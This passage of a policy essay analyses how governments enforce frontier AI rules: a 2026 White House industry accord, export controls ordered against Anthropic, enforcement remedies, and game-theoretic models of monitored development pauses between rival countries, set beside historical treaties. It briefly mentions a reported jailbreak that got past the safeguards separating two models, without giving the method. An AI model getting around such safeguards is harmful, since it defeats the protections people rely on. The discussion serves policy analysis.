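| OpenAI | Supported the June order and the accord, but objected to officials choosing its customers | Light oversight, and freedom to sell new models widely |
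| Google | Supported the June order and the accord | A process that costs a large company little |
| Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Signed the accord | A say in future standards. Nvidia also sells the chips that a limit on training would leave idle |
| Leading the Future | Attacked a sponsor of the RAISE Act | Fewer state duties for the industry |
| Smaller developers | Objected to secret federal criteria | Rules they could prepare for |

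Most of these positions fit the charge that leading firms like rules that protect them, but they fit a sincere wish for moderate oversight equally well. A firm's support is more informative about its motives when the rule would weaken it relative to competitors, and none of the arrangements in the table had clearly done that when the firm endorsed it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House published a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan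 Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- Internal controls will monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also stop models from hacking into other systems.
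- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

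The accord contains no penalties. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump replied, "I think it's morally binding." The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says nobody knows which agency should judge whether the companies are keeping their promises, or what would count as breaking them.

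A federal task force on AI adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December its members met the signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they set:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
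| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for a board committee to have met to review compliance with the accord |

Members of each company's own board will therefore be the first to judge it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators, so they need to do little to meet the December deadline, while the other four may need to do more. A company can meet all of these deadlines without delaying a model.

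Supporters see the accord as the start of a standard. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a positive step and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that breaks a public promise. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) examined fifty older control mechanisms, from referees to second signatures, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. It also notes that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks before statutes made it binding. But the paper examined mechanisms that lasted, so its findings can't show how many voluntary promises failed.

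Critics think the White House's accord with the AI industry takes the place of a law. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson has called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress propose mandatory safeguards. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

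The critics have the better evidence so far, because the officials who arranged the accord have said they prefer it to regulation. Congress could still use the accord as a first draft of a law. If Congress enacted the four layers as written, with a penalty for breaking them, a company already keeping its promises would pay almost nothing extra. A signatory that opposed such a bill would presumably want to be able to abandon its promises later.

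### Federal override and threats to leave

State AI laws face federal pressure. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge these laws in court. The order also threatened states with funding cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the risk of losing federal money gives a governor a reason not to enforce it.

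The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would suspend state AI laws and create some federal duties. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the bill's requirements for transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". One rule would also put every American developer under the same duties from the same date, which makes compliance easier to sustain. But if state laws end when the bill passes and federal oversight begins a year later, supporters of oversight give up the state laws for a promise that a later Congress or agency may not keep. Firm B was in the same position when it had to give up its chance to block the rule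 before firm A paid it.

The bill could keep state laws in force until the federal agency has published its rules and hired enough examiners, and revive them if the agency later misses its inspection targets. Developers would then be better off with a working federal system than with an idle one.

Firms can also threaten to withdraw their products. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Meta did withhold a new Llama model from the EU, one that could handle images as well as text. It said in July 2024 that regulation there was too unpredictable.

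A legislature can judge a developer's threat to leave by comparing the developer's profit in that market with the cost of the rule. A developer that earns $2 billion a year there at a 20 percent margin would give up $400 million in annual profit by leaving. It won't leave to avoid a $20 million audit, but it might if obeying the rule meant delaying its models everywhere. Withholding one model costs much less than leaving, so that threat is more credible. Lawmakers should apply the duty to anyone who sells in the jurisdiction, which makes moving the head office a weak threat.

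### When enforcement would hurt a national champion

Once a law is in force, a firm can publish vague promises and meet them, or persuade officials that enforcing real ones would help its foreign rivals. That argument works because the government often agrees with it. The government wants firms to believe it will punish a breach, but it may prefer not to once its leading developer has committed one.

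Suppose a leading domestic developer skips its safety checks, and the added risk does the country 10 units of harm. Punishing the firm would undo 3 units, because the firm would have to do some of the checks late, but the delay would do 5 units of harm by shrinking the country's lead over foreign rivals. Enforcing the rule after the breach would therefore leave the country 2 units worse off. The firm can foresee this, so it cheats, and the country suffers the full 10 units. If the firm had believed the threat, it would have complied. Compliance would also have slowed the firm, but the harm to the country would have been perhaps 4 units instead of 10.

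The government might still enforce the rule to protect its reputation. It loses 2 now by punishing the firm, but a credible threat would save it 6 the next time, so punishment is worthwhile if the chance of another such breach is above one third. This motive is weaker when the rule slows the firm more. If the harm from each delay rises by 3, the government loses 5 by punishing the firm and a credible threat saves it only 3 the next time, so it would give way even if it were certain to face one more breach.

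The US government should find it easier to enforce a rule that shifts capability between two American developers than one that helps a Chinese developer catch up, because the country keeps whatever lead one American firm loses to the other. This gives any domestic firm under investigation a reason to describe its competition as foreign.

A government's position on AI can change quickly, as it has in the United States. In January 2025, Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had lasted less than fifteen months. When Trump signed his own order in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Koonin argues that no administration could restrain AI development for long, because too many people benefit from it, including doctors and farmers. Koonin's main evidence comes from climate and weapons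 treaties, which have no strong enforcer, so it probably understates what a domestic law can do. Still, a firm deciding whether to spend heavily on compliance has to consider whether the rule will outlast the president who issued it.

### Japanese banks and the Basel accord

Banking has an older example of a rule meant to slow particular competitors. A bank's capital is the owners' money that absorbs its losses, and a bank that needs less of it can lend more cheaply. In the 1980s, Japanese banks were expanding abroad with much less capital than American ones. After the debt crisis of 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more, and the banks complained that they would lose business as a result.

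Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that American officials solved this political problem by pushing for an international standard that would shift costs onto foreign banks, above all Japanese ones. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in 1987. Japan could hardly stay out, because the two countries controlled access to the financial markets in New York and London. The Basel accord of 1988 required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

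Japan won a concession that let banks count up to 45 percent of their unrealised gains on shares as capital. Japanese banks owned shares that had risen enormously in value. Suppose a bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 held shares that had cost 4 and were now worth 12. The gain of 8 would add 3.6 to its capital, almost half of the 8 it needed. Investors seem to have expected Japanese banks to do well. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) found that the banks' shareholders gained about 32 percent over the main events leading to the accord. On that evidence, the rule at first benefited the firms it was supposed to hold back.

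Then the Tokyo stock market fell by more than 60 percent between the end of 1989 and August 1992. In the example above, halving the share price reduces the gain from 8 to 2 and its contribution to capital from 3.6 to 0.9. Many banks also had property loans that borrowers couldn't repay. Strict enforcement would have forced them to cut lending during a slump, so supervisors let them postpone recognising losses. In 1998 the authorities allowed banks to value shares at their original cost and to count gains on land towards capital. Banks also came to rely on tax credits that would have value only if they made profits again.

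The term mock compliance comes from Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of how East Asian countries adopted international financial standards. Walter expects it where real compliance would be expensive for private firms and hard for outsiders to distinguish from the mock kind. Japan's banks fit that description, since most kept reporting ratios above the minimum.

Outsiders eventually noticed, and from 1995 other banks at times charged Japanese banks extra interest on loans, known as the Japan premium, even though their reported capital looked adequate. The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan reported a capital ratio above 8 percent in March 1998. The government nationalised it that October, and it turned out to owe more than it owned.

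An AI regulator could soften a rule in similar ways. It might accept old test results for a new model, or count a planned safeguard as if it already worked. The warning sign would be reported results that stay just good enough while other evidence, such as incident counts, insurance premiums or tests that the developer didn't arrange, gets worse.

### The 2026 export controls on Anthropic

A government can also enforce too harshly against one firm. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.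 Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

The US restrictions on Anthropic were the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In his letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a power to tell a particular exporter that it needs a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company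 that answers a prompt from abroad has exported anything.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the less restricted Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning came from Amazon. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making these claims, but the government published no findings to check them against.

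On 26 June, Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models.

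#### Whether the order was selective

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports. The Defense Secretary then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Officials treated OpenAI more gently, asking it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed.

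However, a real security concern is plausible, because Mythos had shown unusual skill at exploiting security flaws and the government restrained both companies in the same month. On 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing among advanced models (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether it was responding to a danger or punishing an opponent.

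#### The effect on Anthropic's position

Eighteen days of progress equals about 0.7 points on the Epoch index, far less than the error in any one score. Anthropic probably lost less capability than that, because the order interrupted sales and kept foreign employees off the two models but didn't forbid the company from training new ones. OpenAI also lost time, since its limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, according to De Mooy. In September, Artificial Analysis gave the two companies' best models equal scores, so the order doesn't seem to have changed their relative capability much.

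The commercial effects may last longer. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to prepare for similar controls on other frontier models, and cautious customers might keep a second supplier. Anthropic also promised to work with the government on future releases, which could bring its total delay to more than 18 days, depending on what officials ask for.

#### Why selective enforcement weakens deterrence

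A penalty deters a firm only to the extent that cheating makes the penalty more likely. If c is a firm's total chance of a penalty when it cheats, and h is its chance when it is honest, it complies when

(c − h)F ≥ G

Suppose the fine is 3 percent of turnover and a firm that cheats has a 45 percent chance of paying it. If honest firms never pay, the fine deters cheating for gains of up to 1.35 percent of turnover. If an honest firm has a 15 percent chance of paying because officials dislike it, the fine deters it only for gains of up to 0.9 percent. A favoured firm that has a 10 percent chance of paying when it cheats, and none when it is honest, will cheat for any gain above 0.3 percent. Unequal enforcement therefore weakens the rule for both firms, and the disfavoured firm may do better spending money on political connections than on safety.

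The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate". This gives the accord an unwritten penalty, which might make the signatories keep their promises but could equally push them to accept demands unrelated to safety.

### Keeping enforcement steady

Giving officials more power helps when they have failed to enforce the rules because they were too weak, but it can make selective enforcement worse if they were already choosing targets for political reasons.

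| Remedy | Effect on forbearance | Effect on selective enforcement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | Puts the decision further from politicians who want a national champion | Reduces political targeting | The government can still starve it of money or replace its leaders |
| Automatic trigger | Takes the decision away from officials | Treats every firm alike | Officials can soften the measurement |
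| Courts | Help only if the law sets a clear duty to act | Can overturn an unfair order | They are slow compared with AI development |
| Published findings | Expose a breach that officials ignored | Show whether similar firms got similar treatment | Publication alone imposes no penalty |
| Self-regulatory body with legal powers | Gives rivals a formal role in enforcement | Replaces secret orders with written rules and appeals | Members may protect themselves or gang up on one firm |

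#### Agencies and automatic triggers

Japan tried the first two remedies in 1998, when it moved bank supervision from the Ministry of Finance to a new agency, but forbearance didn't end at once. From 2002, under a minister who insisted on it, the agency made the major banks value their loans more strictly. Bad loans fell from 8.4 percent of their lending to 2.9 percent by March 2005, partly because the economy recovered. Independence seems to have been useful, but it took four years and a determined minister to produce results, and AI developers would release many generations of models in that time.

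Japan also introduced automatic measures against banks with too little capital in April 1998, at about the same time as the looser treatment of shares and land began. Officials no longer controlled the response, but they could still change how banks calculated the capital figure that triggered it.

An AI law should base its triggers on facts that officials can't easily redefine. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance. A law could suspend a developer's permission to release new models whenever an audit report is more than 30 days late or inspectors find an undeclared training run. A safety score would be a riskier trigger because officials could change how they calculate it. Any trigger also needs a quick appeal, since an honest firm could lose its permission because its auditor fell ill.

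#### Courts and published findings

Courts protect companies from unfair orders better than they protect the public from an agency that doesn't enforce the rules. Anthropic won its case about the Pentagon's directive in the first court to rule on it. But a company can hardly challenge a decision whose reasons it doesn't know, as the Cato Institute argues, and 18 days is too short for most lawsuits to reach a ruling. American judges usually refuse to intervene when an agency does nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

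Congress can overcome that presumption by telling the agency when it must act. A law could require the agency to issue a written decision within 60 days of any audit that reports a serious breach, and let a rival developer sue if the agency misses the deadline. Rivals have the money and the motive to sue. To discourage harassment, the law should limit the court to ordering a decision and leave the choice of penalty to the agency.

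A written decision is more useful if the public can read it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that secret reviews invite suspicion of cronyism whether the government approves a model or blocks it. Officials have good reason to hide tests that could help an attacker, but they can still publish the rules. De Mooy notes that export controls have long worked this way. Encryption rules gave the key length at which controls applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

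An agency overseeing AI could publish the threshold for review, the deadline, the result and a short reason. Rivals and journalists could then see if two models had the same weakness but only one developer faced an order. Publication would also have made it much easier to assess Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing.

#### A self-regulatory body with legal powers

Thomas (2026) proposes copying FINRA, the body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by industry fees, with a budget of $1.3 billion and more than 3,000 member firms. Membership is compulsory, and FINRA writes binding rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or permanently ban them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, and members can appeal against FINRA's decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

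Under the proposal, Congress would require every frontier developer to join a similar body, which could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Each firm would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. Small rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, while larger ones would take months and need the supervising agency's approval. If a model scored above a danger threshold, its developer would have to pass more tests before releasing it, and the body could suspend a model released without them. Because a statute would require this cooperation, members could agree on common rules without breaking antitrust law.

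This design partly addresses the government's commitment problem. A government may lose by punishing its national champion, but the champion's domestic rivals gain, so they have a reason to insist on enforcement. They may also push for excessive enforcement. On a board of six developers with one seat each, a firm accused of a breach would face five competitors that all benefit from its suspension. The law could let rivals file complaints but leave the verdict to independent members, who would also need to hold a majority of the board's seats.

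All the members might also agree to be lenient with each other. Thomas accepts that a body with perhaps a dozen powerful members needs strong whistleblower protection and a supervisor willing to intervene. FINRA missed Bernie Madoff's fraud, but Thomas argues that a few AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. That is probably true of their finances and public releases, but much less so of what they do with unreleased models.

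The proposal also faces a legal difficulty, because the US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give private organisations. Frazier (2026) urges caution on these grounds in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*. To address this, Thomas would give the supervising agency the final say over rules and penalties, but that also lets a government protect a developer it favours by overturning a penalty. Congress could limit this by letting the private body's decision stand unless the agency published its reasons for reversing it within, say, 30 days, and by letting other developers challenge the reversal in court.

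## Dealing with developers outside the rule and with the passage of time

Even consistent enforcement only binds developers within a government's reach. Opponents of domestic mandates argue that slowing regulated developers lets foreign or open-weight developers take the lead. How serious this risk is depends on how far behind these competitors are and how fast they would catch up.

### How far behind the outsiders are

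By the estimates given earlier, the best open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading closed American models, and China is four to eight months behind the United States. The two estimates partly measure the same thing, because several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

If the outsiders kept up their pace, a ten-week delay for every American developer would cut a four-month lead to about seven weeks, and a second such delay would erase it. But the lead is hard to measure. Four months is about five points on the Epoch index, and with errors of the size described earlier, the true lead could be anywhere from two weeks to more than seven months. Public scores also leave out unreleased models. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so its lead may be longer than public scores show.

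### What followers learn from the leader

Followers make some of their progress by learning from the leader. They read its papers, hire its staff, train on its models' answers and sometimes steal its methods. If the leader stops advancing, they soon have less to learn from it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and through this kind of learning, which economists call diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap in capability. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so diffusion slows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. When the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

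lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here the lead is measured in months, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. If u is close to zero, a follower six months behind catches up in six months. If u is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, and catching up takes 12 months.

The 12 months are an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lag. Gan then calculated that the two figures are consistent if diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress in the full model, where research speeds up over time. The follower would then do only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power could support, which seems low for China, since it has several strong developers. If diffusion supplied only 41 percent of the follower's progress,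 it would catch up in 7.6 months. The pauses in the summer of 2026 were too short to show which figure is closer to the truth.

A rule's effect on the leading developer also depends on what it restricts. A review that delays only a model's release gives followers less to copy in the meantime, whereas a limit on training reduces the leader's technical lead.

#### Domestic limits that backfire

A foreign rival can also change which limits are safest. The AI Futures Project considered a well-run risk cap the best of its four limits. Gan tests similar limits on a leading country. A follower six months behind races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table shows the chance that either country causes a catastrophe. In the middle column, the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff, for example because it can then stop the other. In the last column,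 the danger continues until both have completed it.

| Limit on the leading country | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

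The ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own models, but it slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, and two countries have highly capable models instead of one. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly over the takeoff. These results assume that the follower never changes its plans and that a race is extremely dangerous, so they are better for comparing limits than for predicting risk. Legislators still have reason to test how a proposed limit would affect competition with a foreign rival before adopting it.

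### What an agreement between two rivals needs

A leader that pauses alone can do so for at most 12 months in this model before the follower overtakes it. Two countries that pause together avoid that limit, but each may advance in secret. Gan gives each country one of four payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

These figures are based on each country valuing survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, with control split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. When both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

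Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 1.0. Both would prefer 2.5. To get it, they need enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, with burdens both are willing to accept.

#### Enough monitoring to deter

Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q. The other country then restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0. If inspectors miss the breach or find it too late, the cheat gets 3.2. A country therefore complies when

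2.5 ≥ 1.0q + 3.2(1 − q)

This holds if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The threshold is this low because, compared with complying, a developer gains only 0.7 by cheating successfully but loses 1.5 if it is caught.

At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The monitoring deters a government whose priorities and beliefs match those in the model, but it offers much less protection against one that values winning more highly or wrongly believes its rival is already cheating.

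#### Monitoring cheap enough to accept

Inspectors find a breach at a random time, at an average rate of m findings a month, so the chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance requires m to be 0.032, which means inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach.

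Each country pays 27m for monitoring. It would get 1.0 by refusing the agreement, so it accepts only if

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0

Each country will therefore accept monitoring only up to a rate of 0.056 findings a month. At the start of the pause, the required rate is 0.032, which lowers each country's payoff by 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, so both still gain. But even if they put the entire benefit of the agreement into monitoring, they would have only a 49 percent chance of catching a breach in time. Cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

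### Why the agreement runs out

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and takes less time to catch up. The gap between the two countries' AI models stays the same, but the time to respond shrinks, so inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of catching a breach.

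| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring cost per country | Each country's payoff after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Once the window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would prefer racing to paying for inspections.

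This is a variant of Powell's commitment problem. In his examples the balance of power shifts openly, but here the visible gap never changes, so a government that watched only the other side's models would miss the danger.

The date when the agreement ends depends on its terms and on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes more valuable to both, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, the United States and China would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, so they would need much cheaper monitoring or stronger terms than these. They could also limit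 the purchase of new chips, since in this model the window shrinks only because computing power grows.

#### The assumptions behind the date

The values Gan assigns to survival and control are not based on evidence. When Gan replaces the game's risk estimates with those from the takeoff model, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader at first would rather let a cheater win than restart a race that would probably kill everyone. Its threat to restart the race becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If takeoff is much safer, a race carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement collapses almost immediately.

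Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the same scenario, even if a follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full three years, the leader would still complete the takeoff first, so the agreement is much easier to keep if only finishing first matters.

The leader always needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead by cheating. If growing computing power shortened that time too, the agreement would end at month 12.4. More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower six months behind that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need to copy could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost.

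The model assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation, and its cost of monitoring excludes the secrets that inspections might reveal. Even when an agreement is possible, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race. The exact date therefore deserves little trust. The shrinking of the window is a more robust result, because it appears in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all.

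### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rival powers have tried to freeze their relative strength before. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also capped new battleships at 35,000 tons each, largely stopped battleship construction for ten years, and limited aircraft carriers.

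Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American total and got 60. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, so American negotiators knew that Japan would settle for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack Japan. Japan also avoided a building race against a much richer country. The terms resemble those that might persuade firm B, since they compensated the weaker side with something other than a larger share.

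The signatories obeyed the main limits but competed in ways the treaty left open. It capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each without limiting their number, so navies built many of almost exactly that size. Carriers under 10,000 tons didn't count towards a navy's total carrier allowance, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to weigh about 8,000. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed both gaps for the three largest navies. A developer that keeps a training run just below 10²⁶ operations would be exploiting a threshold in much the same way.

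Some signatories also cheated. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 10 percent. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the British confirmed the excess only in 1936, when one of the ships came to Gibraltar for repairs nearly five years after entering service.

Japan eventually withdrew openly. Many of its officers had never accepted the lower ratio, and their influence grew after the London treaty and Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Congress had left the American fleet below its treaty limits for years, but in 1934 it authorised building up to them, which would have reduced Japan's actual advantage. Japan demanded equality that year, and the United States and Britain refused. In December Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The following year it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000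 tons.

The treaty slowed the race in battleships for well over a decade. It lasted longer than Gan's agreement partly because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so rivals had time to respond. Its end also shows that a country's view of a deal can change with its politics, as Japan's did. Gan's game leaves out this danger because it holds each country's payoffs fixed. An AI treaty would need an exit clause suited to a faster technology. Two years' notice would be useless if a country could resume training on the day it gave notice and overtake its rival within a year. The clause should keep limits and inspections in force until the notice period ends, and allow the other side to prepare in the meantime.

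### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with outsiders much more successfully. Its members agreed first to cut and later to end production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. The same objection applied as with AI, because a country that stayed outside could have taken the business that members gave up.

The protocol made this unattractive by banning trade in CFCs with non-members. Non-members could not sell the chemicals to members and, before long, could not buy from them either. The protocol could take effect only once it had at least 11 members accounting for two thirds of world consumption, so the ban covered most of the market from the beginning. Developing countries got ten extra years, and in 1990 members created a fund to pay their costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after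 the fund was in place. Every country eventually joined.

The industry's position helped too. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and an international rule would put its foreign competitors under the same limits.

Gan's figures show how much a trade penalty could help an AI agreement. If a country caught cheating lost a further 1.0 in trade, leaving it with nothing, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 32 to 22 percent. The shortest workable window would fall from 6.89 to about 4.4 months, and the agreement would last until about month 31 instead of month 19. This assumes that the other country would impose the penalty and lose nothing by doing so.

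Staying outside the rule is more tempting with AI than it was with CFCs. CFCs had affordable substitutes and little military value, while a country that gives up a more capable model may have nothing to replace it. CFC violations could also be detected through atmospheric measurements, though slowly. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air.

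### Options for AI

#### Conditions on market access

The closest equivalent of the protocol's trade ban is a rule that nobody may sell an AI model in a country without passing its safety checks. Suppose a foreign developer would lose 15 percent of its profit by submitting to the checks. The developer will leave a country that supplies only 10 percent of its profit, but it will comply if a group of countries that supplies 35 percent adopts the same rule. Governments could agree, as in the protocol, that the rule takes effect only when countries representing enough of the market have joined.

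The European Union has not managed this alone. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the EU has yet to show in AI its ability to set rules that others copy, and that many potential imitators have turned elsewhere. It attributes criticism of European regulation partly to Europe's shortage of frontier developers, though a large market can impose conditions on developers without having any of its own.

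Denying market access works poorly against developers that give their models away, because they have few sales to lose and anyone can download their models from abroad. A government could still forbid cloud companies to host unchecked models and require large businesses to use checked ones. That would reduce the commercial advantage of staying outside the rule, but it would do little to stop criminals or a foreign army from using unchecked models.

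#### Chip controls and security

Export controls on chips slow the follower directly. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under an American licence, and the Commerce Department has also restricted their use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. If so, the controls still work to some extent, but each Chinese advance in chipmaking weakens them.

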